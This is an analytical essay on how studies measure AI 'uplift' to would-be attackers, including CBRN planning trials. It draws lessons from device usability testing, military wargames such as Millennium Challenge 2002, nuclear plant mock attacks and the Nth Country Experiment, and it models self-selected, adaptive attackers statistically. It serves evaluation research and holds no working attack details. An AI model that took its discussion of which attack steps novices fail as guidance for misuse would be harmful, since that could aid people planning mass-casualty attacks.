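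The Los Alamos pilot had a control group, but the staff weakened the comparison by helping participants who got stuck. This was a sensible way to learn about the later stages, but it meant that a participant who would have failed could count as a success. The researchers caution against taking the internet group's high success rate at face value. In device validation, by contrast, test staff must not influence how participants use the device.

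Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies. That is true of someone designing safeguards, who needs to know how the AI helps. But a developer about to release a model has to decide whether its safeguards are adequate, and that decision requires an estimate of uplift, which a list of interesting interactions can't provide.

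The two kinds of study work best in sequence. A small descriptive study can find the steps where novices get stuck and suggest how AI might help. Researchers can then test those steps in a randomised trial in which staff don't step in to help participants. This would also use a large trial's budget better than finding out after eight weeks that almost everyone had failed at the same point.

### Known users and a fixed task

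A device maker knows who its users are and what they are trying to do, and it can recruit them. Everyone who uses a glucose meter has to get blood onto the strip, so improving that step helps all of them. A person trying to misuse AI who can't manage a step may pay someone else to do it or change the plan to avoid it. Researchers who study a fixed task therefore observe the barriers to only one way of reaching a goal, and a misuser may choose another.

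Device regulators exclude deliberate misuse from usability testing. Research Collective reports that the August 2026 revision defines abnormal use as a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer can't reasonably prevent through the user interface. Usability tests therefore don't cover someone who tampers with a meter to hurt a relative, whereas misuse studies are about people who intend harm.

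Regulators' rules about when to test again would also work badly for AI. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that, under separate guidance from May 2026, the information a manufacturer has to submit depends partly on whether a change affects the interface, the users or the critical tasks. At a public briefing, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said a brief summary is enough if a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects gut lesions but leaves the screen unchanged. A new touchscreen for programming an implanted pump, however, requires a new validation test. With a chatbot, the interface may stay the same while the model behind it becomes able to help with a step that had stopped every earlier user.

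A developer that finds such a step could try to restore the barrier, much as a device maker redesigns a confusing display. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. Such refusals would also hinder students and technicians, and a determined novice could look for the manufacturer's manual instead. Before adopting the restriction, a developer should test whether novices who meet the refusals fail more often, just as a device maker has to test its own changes.

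## Free-play and scripted opponents in security exercises

A novice refused by an AI model can look for another way to reach the goal, but a participant in a trial with a fixed task usually can't. Similarly, when military planners test a plan against an opponent who does only what they expect, the test is easy to repeat but may make the plan look better than it is.

A red team is a group that takes the adversary's side to test a plan, a defence or an idea. A scripted opponent carries out moves that the organisers wrote in advance. In free play, the opponent chooses its own moves within the rules. Adjudication is the process of deciding what each move achieves, for example whether a simulated missile sinks a ship.

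In AI safety, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model do something it shouldn't. Paskov and colleagues point out that this testing often lacks the controlled structure researchers need to estimate an AI's effect.

### Three ways to decide what a move achieves

Suppose one team is guarding a warehouse in a tabletop exercise, and the intruders announce that they will bribe the night cleaner. Under rigid adjudication, the organisers apply fixed rules and tables, often with dice, so the intruders can't try bribery unless the rules cover it. Under free adjudication, an experienced umpire decides what would probably happen. Under argument-based adjudication, used in matrix games, the intruders give reasons why the bribe would work and the guards give reasons why it wouldn't. The umpire then sets odds based on the arguments and rolls dice.

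| Adjudication | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Covers only what the designers foresaw | High, because the same move always has the same odds |
| Free | Covers unexpected moves, as far as the umpire understands them | Low, because another umpire may rule differently |
| Matrix | Covers unexpected moves and draws on the players' knowledge | Fairly low, because persuasive players may get better odds, though others can check the recorded arguments |

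The Prussian army used rigid rules in its wargames in the 1820s. By the 1870s some officers preferred an umpire's judgement, partly because consulting tables slowed the games.

A game can combine free play with rigid adjudication, as chess does. But free play has little value if the umpires can ignore what the players do. In Unified Vision 2001, an American military game, the controllers told the red team that it had lost all 21 of its deeply buried missiles, although the other side had never found them. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, the controllers assumed that future sensors would have found them.

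### Millennium Challenge 2002

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, played on the red side in Unified Vision and complained about how the organisers used its results. They promised him free play in the following year's exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly through better information and coordination, and described it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. It combined live and simulated forces, involved more than 13,500 military personnel at 25 locations, and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

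In the scenario, set in 2007, Van Riper played a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf against an American side called Blue. He gave his own account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. He expected Blue to intercept electronic messages, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights to direct aircraft on the ground. When an ultimatum and Blue's ship movements convinced him that an attack was coming, he struck first with missiles from land, sea and air. According to popular accounts, he sank 16 warships.

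A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that the attack had destroyed or disabled major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers recorded a much smaller loss of four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. A fault in the simulation, discovered later, had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer removed every hit by such a missile, his count of losses fell by only one ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

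Other restrictions limited Van Riper's choices:

- From nine at night until nine in the morning, his forces could not start a major attack. Under one version of the rules, Blue could.
- From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing him. Some of these told the opposing force to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them.
- The director refused to let him use simulated chemical weapons.
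- When Blue could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, the controllers had the opposing force surrender two of them.

The controllers even scripted where the rogue commander would be until Blue killed him on the planned date. Van Riper concluded that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who could win. The command acknowledged in its final report that the constraints had eventually scripted the outcome and ensured a Blue victory.

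### An experiment or a rehearsal?

General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the event at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had judged it as an exercise, when it was mainly an experiment on new concepts. The live forces also limited what either side could do. For instance, the large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so Kernan could not wait for chemicals on a landing site to disperse, as a commander could in a real war.

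He also argued that the early defeat was partly an artefact of how the exercise was set up. The live ships had to use approved training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved Blue's virtual fleet there too, although the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had switched off part of the ships' simulated self-defence because it was firing at civilian traffic.

Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experimentation, said the command had still learned from the defeat. Its new intelligence process was supposed to warn Blue's staff of such an attack but had failed. Kernan reported that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, which counts against the accusation that the command approved everything it set out to test.

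*Six Rules for Wargaming*, a War on the Rocks article by Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, is much more critical. Both had worked on red teams connected with the event. They distinguish an exercise, which rehearses procedures with real forces, from an experiment, which is a repeatable test of a hypothesis. Millennium Challenge tried to be both, as well as a wargame between two sides, so nobody could analyse any of the three properly. They add that the people who had developed the concepts also oversaw both teams, the controllers and the analysis.

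Refloating the fleet was a reasonable way to avoid wasting thousands of people's time. Scripted events could test whether commanders could plan and communicate with the new tools, but not whether Blue would beat an enemy who decided for himself when to turn on his radars. Even without the scripting, Millennium Challenge would have been a weak experiment, because no second Blue force fought the same enemy using the old methods.

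Uplift researchers may also have to reset a task when a participant does something unexpected. They should record the original result first and report it separately. Anderson and Dilegge's objection to letting a concept's developers judge it also applies to AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the results of their own uplift studies.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's force-on-force inspections are a compromise between a script and free play. A trained mock adversary attacks a nuclear plant, and the plant's guards respond as they would to a real attack. Planners design each attack to probe the site's weaknesses, but they must stay within the design-basis threat, which describes the characteristics, equipment, methods of attack and tactics of the adversary that the plant must be able to withstand.

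The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises that the agency carried out in 18 inspections in 2025, including one inspection at a nuclear fuel facility. The agency rated the defence effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. A rating of "effective" applies only to the defined threat, so the guards might fail against real attackers with more people or better equipment.

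Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April 2026 for the NRC to stop leading the exercises by 2028. Plant operators will then run them while the NRC observes. The agency's staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, but under the approved plan they will observe only one.

The staff had also proposed dropping the terms that rate each outcome, to focus on correcting weaknesses. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that operators would be allowed to write the attack scenario themselves, subject to NRC approval. Annual inspection time would fall from 287 hours to between 149 and 170.

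The NRC says its wider reforms remove duplication and unnecessary burdens. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* argues that the reforms undo almost all of the improvements made since the September 11 attacks. Dropping the ratings might make operators more willing to try simulated attacks that could embarrass them. But an operator that writes the scenario and runs the exercise could also make it easy.

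Uplift researchers could borrow the idea of a defined threat by specifying a team's size, skills, budget and time, then letting the team choose how to pursue a harmless goal. Teams with and without AI would otherwise have the same resources, so their results could be compared. As with the nuclear plants, the results would apply only to adversaries within those limits.

### The Nth Country Experiment

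An early study, the Nth Country Experiment, gave its participants almost complete freedom. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab in Livermore, California, started it in 1964 to find out whether a country without weapons experts could design a nuclear bomb from public information. The "Nth country" was whichever country might get the bomb next.

The laboratory recruited three young physicists who had doctorates but no experience with weapons. They had no access to secret information. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test in writing, and weapons experts sent back a result without revealing whether it came from a real test or a calculation. This was a form of free adjudication by umpires who knew the subject unusually well.

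After about three person-years of work, spread over two and a half years, the physicists produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. This single success was enough to show that capable non-specialists could produce one.

The experiment had several limits. The physicists produced a design on paper and did not have to obtain materials or build anything. The experts' answers also replaced a testing programme that a real country would have had to run itself. The experiment had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure how much any particular source of information had helped. Because the physicists had doctorates, their results are a poor guide to what novices can do.

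The physicists rejected an easier type of design partly because a harder one would be a more impressive achievement. Someone who only wanted a weapon might have chosen the easier one. Volunteers in an uplift study may likewise pick the most interesting route, even when an attacker would prefer a dull but reliable one.

### Wargames as experiments

Some researchers now run many similar games and change one thing between them. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Andrew Reddie and colleagues argued that traditional wargames involve too few players and too little control to support strong conclusions. Their online game SIGNAL lets researchers vary the weapons available to players and record every move. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider explain how political scientists can use games to study decisions that are rare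 or hard to observe, such as those in a nuclear crisis. They also discuss recruitment, bias, and how far the results apply outside the game.

Recruitment matters because differences between players can change the result. An online game can attract many players, but most will have no command experience. Experienced officers are more realistic players, but few are available, and they may bring the habits of one service.

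Playing in teams makes the samples even smaller, because each team produces only one result. If AI raises the success rate from 30% to 60%, a study with 50 people working separately in each arm has about 87% power to detect the difference. If the same people work in ten teams of five per arm, and the success rates are unchanged, power falls to about 26%.

Umpires can also introduce error. In a wargame Japan held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, umpires cancelled the sinking of Japanese ships (U.S. Naval Institute, 2002). Japan lost four aircraft carriers in the real battle. An umpire who expects AI to help might similarly favor teams that have it when a result is unclear.

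Researchers can reduce this problem by having two umpires judge each move independently, without knowing which teams used AI. Staff may first have to rewrite the teams' proposals in a standard form, because an umpire might recognise a chatbot's prose. Researchers can also compare the two umpires' rulings to see how much the results depend on who is judging.

Running a game as an experiment doesn't guarantee usable data. CNA, a US research organisation, describes a Naval War College experiment on how command styles affect a team's shared understanding of a situation. Technical and logistical difficulties left the researchers unsure how reliable the results were.

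### What a fixed route can hide

A fixed protocol makes the arms of an uplift study easy to compare, but the result can overstate or understate uplift if people outside the study can choose another route. Suppose novices can break into a practice computer network by route A or route B. The table shows invented success rates for two situations, assuming that people who are free to choose always take the better route.

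| Situation | Route A without AI, then with it | Route B without AI, then with it | Uplift in a trial of route A | Uplift with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes a second route practical | 10%, 10% | 2%, 30% | None | 20 points |
| A second route is already easier | 10%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 20 points | None |

A trial of route A would miss the danger in the first situation and raise a false alarm in the second, where AI helps only with route A and nobody needs to take that route.

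Free play is harder to score on some tasks than on others. On a practice network, software can check whether a participant opened a protected file, whatever route they took. Plans that nobody carries out are much harder to compare, and researchers have to rely on expert ratings, as RAND did in its 2024 red-team study of attack planning. Experts may rate a short, conventional plan below an ambitious one even if the conventional plan is more likely to work.

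### A two-stage design

Free play can identify routes worth testing, much as a small descriptive study can identify steps. A randomised trial can then measure how much AI helps on each route.

In the free-play stage, researchers would randomly assign small teams to work towards a harmless goal with or without AI. Every team would have the same budget, time and equipment. Observers would record which routes the teams considered, which they chose and where they got stuck. Both groups are necessary because AI might change which routes teams choose as well as how likely they are to succeed.

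For the trial, researchers would turn the most important routes into fixed tasks and recruit new participants. They would randomly assign each person to a route and to an arm, then score everyone by the same rules. They would need new participants because they would probably pick the routes where AI seemed most helpful, and on some of those the apparent benefit would have been due to chance.

The two stages can then produce one estimate. If a is the share of people who choose route A,

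overall success rate = a × success rate on A + (1 − a) × success rate on B

In this example, the success rates are the same as in the first row of the table, but now not everyone finds the better route. Without AI, 80% of people choose A, and the overall success rate is 8.4%. With AI, 40% choose A, and the rate is 22%. If AI had improved people's work without changing their choices, the rate would have been 14%. So 5.6 points of the 13.6-point gain come from better work on the original mix of routes, and the other 8 come from better choices.

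This estimate would be rough. If nine of 15 teams with AI choose route B, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 32% to 84%. That uncertainty alone means the overall success rate with AI could range from about 16% to 27%. The calculation also assumes that people assigned to a route do as well as people who choose it, although those who choose it may have relevant skills.

The free-play stage would miss some routes. Fifteen teams could easily miss a route that only one team in 20 would choose, just as 15 users can miss a rare error in a device test. Participants can't pursue routes that would be illegal or dangerous to test, and a new model might open up others after the free-play stage ends. The trial would also stop people from switching routes when one fails, which is one of the main things free play allows.

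## Why self-selected, adaptive attackers break the assumptions of cooperative trials

Free play lets participants choose their own route, but researchers still select them and ask them to make an attempt. Attackers select themselves, decide when to try and when to give up, and may change their plans when someone tries to stop them. A developer who uses a trial to judge how dangerous a model is has to draw conclusions about such attackers from the results of cooperative volunteers.

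The argument has six premises:

1. Participants resemble attackers in every way that affects how much AI helps.
2. The average effect among participants is the effect that matters.
3. The task follows the route that attackers would take.
4. AI changes how often attempts succeed, but not how many attempts people make.
5. Participants try as hard as attackers would, and persist for as long.
6. Defenders' responses stay the same.

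Random assignment makes the comparison between a trial's arms fair, but it supports none of these premises. Neither does a larger sample.

### Proxy participants

Of the 16 uplift studies that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues, seven aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. Researchers can't recruit attackers for such a study, so they use proxy participants such as students, professionals or experts in the field, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

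*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, points out that researchers have to make assumptions about which of an attacker's traits matter most. Recruiting whoever is convenient can also distort the sample. An AI company's own employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know far more about the subject.

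Some researchers ask participants to play the part of an attacker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Each participant received a profile, about a page long, of a fictional attacker with a life history, a motive and a fixed budget. The profile tells participants how much money they can plan to spend, but it can't make them afraid of arrest.

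However, participants don't have to resemble attackers in every respect. An LLM's explanation of how to keep cells sterile should be about as useful to a volunteer as to a criminal with the same training. This is a good defence of trials that measure technical skill, but a weaker one where secrecy matters. A criminal may avoid asking a chatbot direct questions that could leave a record, and so might get less help than a volunteer who can ask anything on a study laptop.

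Using proxy participants in place of real attackers can make a trial overstate or understate the danger. Attackers may be less able than the Boston undergraduates who made up most of the participants in the Active Site trial, and they may have worse equipment and more to fear. But they may also have years to work, or skills that the trial's entry rules excluded. Righetti writes in his article for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

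### Averages and selection on gains

A trial that included every kind of attacker could still produce a misleading average if people who gain a lot from AI are overrepresented among attackers. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects.

Suppose everyone has a 5% chance of success without AI. With AI, 1% of people have a 50% chance and the rest still have 5%. The average success rate in a large trial would rise only to 5.45%. But if that 1% of people make up 30% of attackers, AI would raise the attackers' average to 18.5%, more than triple their rate without it.

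Economists call a similar pattern "selection on gains". People who expect a degree to raise their earnings a lot are more likely to go to university, so graduates tend to gain more from their degrees than randomly chosen people would. Similarly, would-be attackers may carry on if a chatbot solves their first few problems and give up if it doesn't help.

Let G be the number of percentage points that AI adds to a person's chance of success. Let A be 1 for people who attempt an attack and 0 for everyone else, and let P(A) be the share of people who attempt one. Then

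average gain among attackers = average gain among everyone + Cov(G, A) ÷ P(A)

The covariance, Cov(G, A), is positive if people who gain more from AI are more likely to attempt an attack. Attackers are rare, so P(A) is small, and dividing by it turns even a weak association into a large difference. If one person in 10,000 attempts an attack, a correlation of about 0.03 between G and A is enough to produce the 18.5% in the example.

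The trial's average could still be right for attackers. If hatred or ideology drives them, and neither has much to do with a talent for using chatbots, the covariance is about zero. It could even be negative, for instance if trained scientists gain most from AI but have careers to lose. The example also requires the 1% to be about 42 times as likely as other people to attempt an attack. Such strong selection would be surprising for a trait such as patience with chatbots. It is more believable for laboratory training, which could both give someone the idea of a biological attack and help them use an LLM's advice.

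An ordinary trial would need about 38,000 people per arm to detect a rise from 5% to 5.45% with 80% power, and it still wouldn't show who becomes an attacker.

Decision rules for trials can also depend on the average. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if the average score on some measure rises by at least 10% of the measure's range and the rise is statistically significant. Both conditions must hold whether participants use AI to write a plan from scratch or to improve one they already have. If the measure were a chance of success from 0 to 100%, the average would have to rise by ten points. A 45-point gain in 1% of participants would fall far short; about 22% would have to gain that much. Setting the rule in advance protects against mistaking noise for danger, but a rule based on averages suits a threat from typical novices better than a threat from a few unusual ones.

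### Carrying a result over to attackers

Statisticians have methods for estimating a treatment's effect in a population that differs from the one in the trial. The simplest divides people into groups and reweights the trial's results:

effect among attackers = sum over groups of (effect in the group × share of attackers in the group)

For example, AI might add 2 percentage points to the success rate of beginners and 20 points to that of trained people. In a trial with 90% beginners and 10% trained people, the average gain is 3.8 points. If half of the attackers are trained, the average gain across all attackers is 11 points.

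Reweighting a trial's results to represent attackers works only if the trial includes every kind of person found among them, a condition called overlap. Active Site recruited only novices, so reweighting its results can't produce an estimate for trained biologists. Researchers must also have measured every trait that both changes AI's effect and differs between participants and attackers. If attackers are much more patient than volunteers, and patient people get more out of an LLM, matching the two groups by education won't correct the estimate.

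Medical researchers can often survey the patients to whom they want to apply a trial's results. Nobody has a representative survey of people planning biological attacks, so each group's share in the formula is a guess. The calculation is still useful if researchers publish results for each group, because readers can then put in their own guesses and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Routes that nobody tested

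One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can't study anything without restricting the possible routes, and warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

In the Amazon study, the first step of a chemical or biological attack was to choose a type of weapon, an agent and a target, but the researchers made these choices for the participants. This made the plans comparable but removed decisions that an attacker might want an LLM's advice on. Equipment also limits participants' choices in laboratory studies. McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers may be able to afford to supply only one of several techniques that could achieve the same result. Researchers can allow more freedom if participants only write plans, but many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that written plans represent real threats well.

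A fixed route can still support a reassuring conclusion if experts choose the one they know of that would be easiest for someone with AI. If novices with AI fail on that route, harder routes should be less worrying. Experts should estimate how hard each route would be with AI because AI can change which route is easiest, as it did in the earlier example of the practice network. They should rank the routes again when models improve.

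### More attempts at the same success rate

The expected number of successful attacks depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed:

expected successes = number of attempts × success rate per attempt

With a success rate of 5%, 10 attempts produce 0.5 successes on average and 20 attempts produce one. If AI encourages 10 more attempts, it doubles the expected number of successes without helping anyone perform better. The expected number can rise even if the success rate falls. If AI draws in less capable people and the rate drops to 3%, 20 attempts still produce 0.6 successes on average, more than the original 0.5.

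Researchers who assign everyone to attempt a task can't observe how AI affects the number of people who try, because they have fixed that number. AI could increase attempts by making a project look feasible, by saving time on each try, or by encouraging a bad plan. It could also reduce attempts if an accurate answer convinces someone that the project is hopeless.

The best argument for ignoring attempts is that feasibility doesn't seem to limit them. Many simple forms of violence are within most people's reach, yet very few people commit them. If attacks are rare because few people are willing to cause mass harm, AI may create few new attackers. But AI could still persuade an existing attacker to try a biological weapon instead of a simpler one, which would raise the number of biological attempts even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

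A different kind of experiment could measure how AI affects people's decisions to attempt a project. Researchers could offer a large group of people a prize for completing a difficult, harmless project, give a random half access to AI, let everyone decide whether to start, and compare how many in each half do. However, AI's effect on people's willingness to pursue a prize may be a poor guide to its effect on their willingness to commit a crime.

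### Effort, cheating and repeated tries

McCaslin and colleagues say that a study's payments should make participants about as motivated as the determined people in many threat models. They suggest hourly pay suited to participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones. But bonuses also give people in the control arm a reason to use forbidden AI or get tips from the other arm.

Researchers can reduce rule-breaking by monitoring study devices and keeping the study arms separate. Practitioners also told Paskov and colleagues about "amnesty" periods after a study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers can then check whether the result holds without those participants, though this has the usual drawbacks of a per-protocol analysis.

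Unequal effort doesn't necessarily change every measure of uplift. If attackers' persistence doubles the success rate both with and without AI, the risk ratio stays the same and the risk difference doubles. But persistence could also replace AI. Someone with three years to work might discover by trial and error what an LLM would have explained in the first week, so a short trial would overstate what AI adds for that person. Or persistence could make AI more useful, as people learn which answers to trust. Zhang and colleagues let novices work with LLMs for up to 13 hours on a task because real attackers could also spend hours refining plans with several models, but results from 13 hours of work provide little evidence about what happens after a year.

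Repeated tries are particularly hard to judge from a single success rate. If p is the chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 5%, this reaches 64% after 20 tries. But one person's tries are rarely independent. A person who lacks a necessary skill may fail every time, and a failed try may attract the police. The table compares three invented cases, each with an average success rate of 5% on the first try.

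| Number of tries | Independent tries | 10% of people succeed on half their tries, others never | Each failure brings a 20% chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 16% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 21% |

Learning from mistakes would raise an attacker's chance of success on later attempts, while repeating an undetected mistake would lower it. The Active Site trial's success rates already include repeated attempts, so treating its 5.2% completion rate as the chance of success on a single try and then scaling it up for a persistent attacker would count some of that repetition twice.

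### Opponents who respond to each other

A developer may close a suspicious account, and its owner may then open another or run a different model on their own computer. A trial usually leaves out this exchange. Gupta and colleagues asked experts on terrorism and organised crime to estimate whether security forces would stop each phase of a plan. This accounts for defenders but not their later responses. After the study found material uplift in the radiological plans, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters. Results in follow-up tests no longer exceeded the thresholds, so the original results describe the model only as it was before these changes.

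Holding defences fixed is reasonable for measuring what a model could do without safeguards, but much less so for predicting attacks. Analysts of terrorism have argued for years about whether they can treat an opponent's choices as ordinary probabilities.

A common formula for terrorism risk multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and its consequences. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended this kind of analysis in 2010, claiming that judging such probabilities is not fundamentally different from judging those of natural disasters or engineering failures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike hurricanes, can read a forecast and change their plans. If experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks, an attacker might avoid the top two because he expects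 strong defences there and the bottom two because they look too difficult, which would make the third the most likely.

A published uplift trial could have the same effect by showing attackers which steps most people fail. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board assess the ethical risks before they published the Active Site results.

Brown and Cox also point out that the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" depends on the attacker's patience. Someone who waits for a 90% chance will succeed more often than someone with the same skills who goes ahead at 30%. Participants in a trial can't wait for a better opportunity after it ends, so their success rate misses much of the effect of waiting.

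In another of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. Before choosing, he may be able to research whether a plan would work. The table follows from their figures, assuming that this research is always right and that he gives up if he learns that both plans would fail.

| What he can research | Chance of an attack | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance of a successful attack |
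|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Plan B only | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Both plans | 72% | 100% | 72% |

An LLM that could do this research would raise the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72% without helping anyone carry out either plan. Researchers who assigned people to a plan and measured how well they carried it out would find no uplift. The case in the bottom row has the fewest attacks because the attacker sometimes gives up, and Brown and Cox describe it as the lowest risk for that reason. But a successful attack is more likely in that case than when he can research neither plan.

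The attacker's research also changes the best defence. In their example, an undefended attack that succeeds kills a million people. If the attacker can't research the plans, defending only against plan B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget between the plans saves 480,000. If he can research plan B, he switches to plan A whenever he learns that B would fail. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000.

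Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider information they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the usual formula misleads in practice, and their own example assumes the defender knows the attacker's goal and both of his options. Intelligence agencies sometimes know a lot about a particular group, and their estimates may then be better than none.

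Boaz Golany and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in their 2009 paper "Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not". A defender facing chance events should spend money where it reduces the expected loss most, but a defender facing an opponent who looks for the weakest point should reduce the largest loss the opponent could cause, which often means spreading the money more widely.

Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between using fixed probabilities of attack and assuming a perfectly informed opponent. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs, and uses them to calculate how likely the attacker is to choose each attack. These estimates change when a new defence or AI model changes the attacker's options. An uplift trial can supply one input, the success rates on a given route with and without AI. Estimates of the attacker's goals and beliefs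 would still come mostly from expert judgement, so a detailed analysis could make weak guesses look precise.

### What the remedies can repair

Using well-paid experts, such as working biologists or professional security testers, as stand-ins for attackers would extend a trial's results to skilled people, whom novice trials exclude. Unlike real attackers, though, these experts wouldn't risk prison. Righetti adds that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is original research.

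Testing several routes reduces the chance of missing the important one, but it leaves fewer people on each. If a study splits 150 people per arm across five routes, each route has only 30 per arm, which is enough to find a very large effect but not to rule out a moderate one.

Researchers can account for selection by reporting bounds on attackers' average gain. In the example where 1% of people gain 45 points and the rest gain nothing, that average must be between zero and 45 points, however attackers are selected. This range is too wide to be very useful. Researchers can narrow it by assuming a limit on the strength of selection, and use a sensitivity analysis to show the result for a series of such limits.

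| How many times as likely the 1% are to attempt an attack | Attackers' success rate with AI |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 5.45% |
| 5 | 7.2% |
| 12 | 9.9% |
| 42 | 18.5% |

Suppose a developer would add safeguards if AI raised attackers' success rate from 5% to at least 10%. The developer could report that the trial found almost no uplift, but that the conclusion would reverse if the people who gain from AI were more than about 12 times as likely as everyone else to attempt an attack. Experts could then debate whether that is plausible.

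The same statement should also cover the number of attempts. If the developer instead cares about the expected number of successful attacks, that number would double if attempts rose by about 83% with no selection, or by about 40% if the people who gain were five times as likely to attempt an attack. An analyst who wouldn't worry about selection or a rise in attempts alone may still worry about a moderate amount of both.

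These calculations assume that researchers know how many people gain from AI and by how much. Researchers can't learn this from a small trial, so they should vary those figures too. If 2% of people, rather than 1%, gained 45 points, the conclusion about doubling the success rate would reverse once those people were only about six times as likely as others to attempt an attack.

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the action whose worst result is least bad across all the probabilities that fit the evidence. This is sensible when a mistake would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate how attackers select themselves or how many attempts they will make. But the answer depends on which possibilities the analyst includes. If they include an attacker whom AI makes almost certain to succeed, the method may lead them to restrict every capable model, whatever the trial results. Developers should therefore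 publish the range of possibilities they considered and explain why they excluded more extreme cases.
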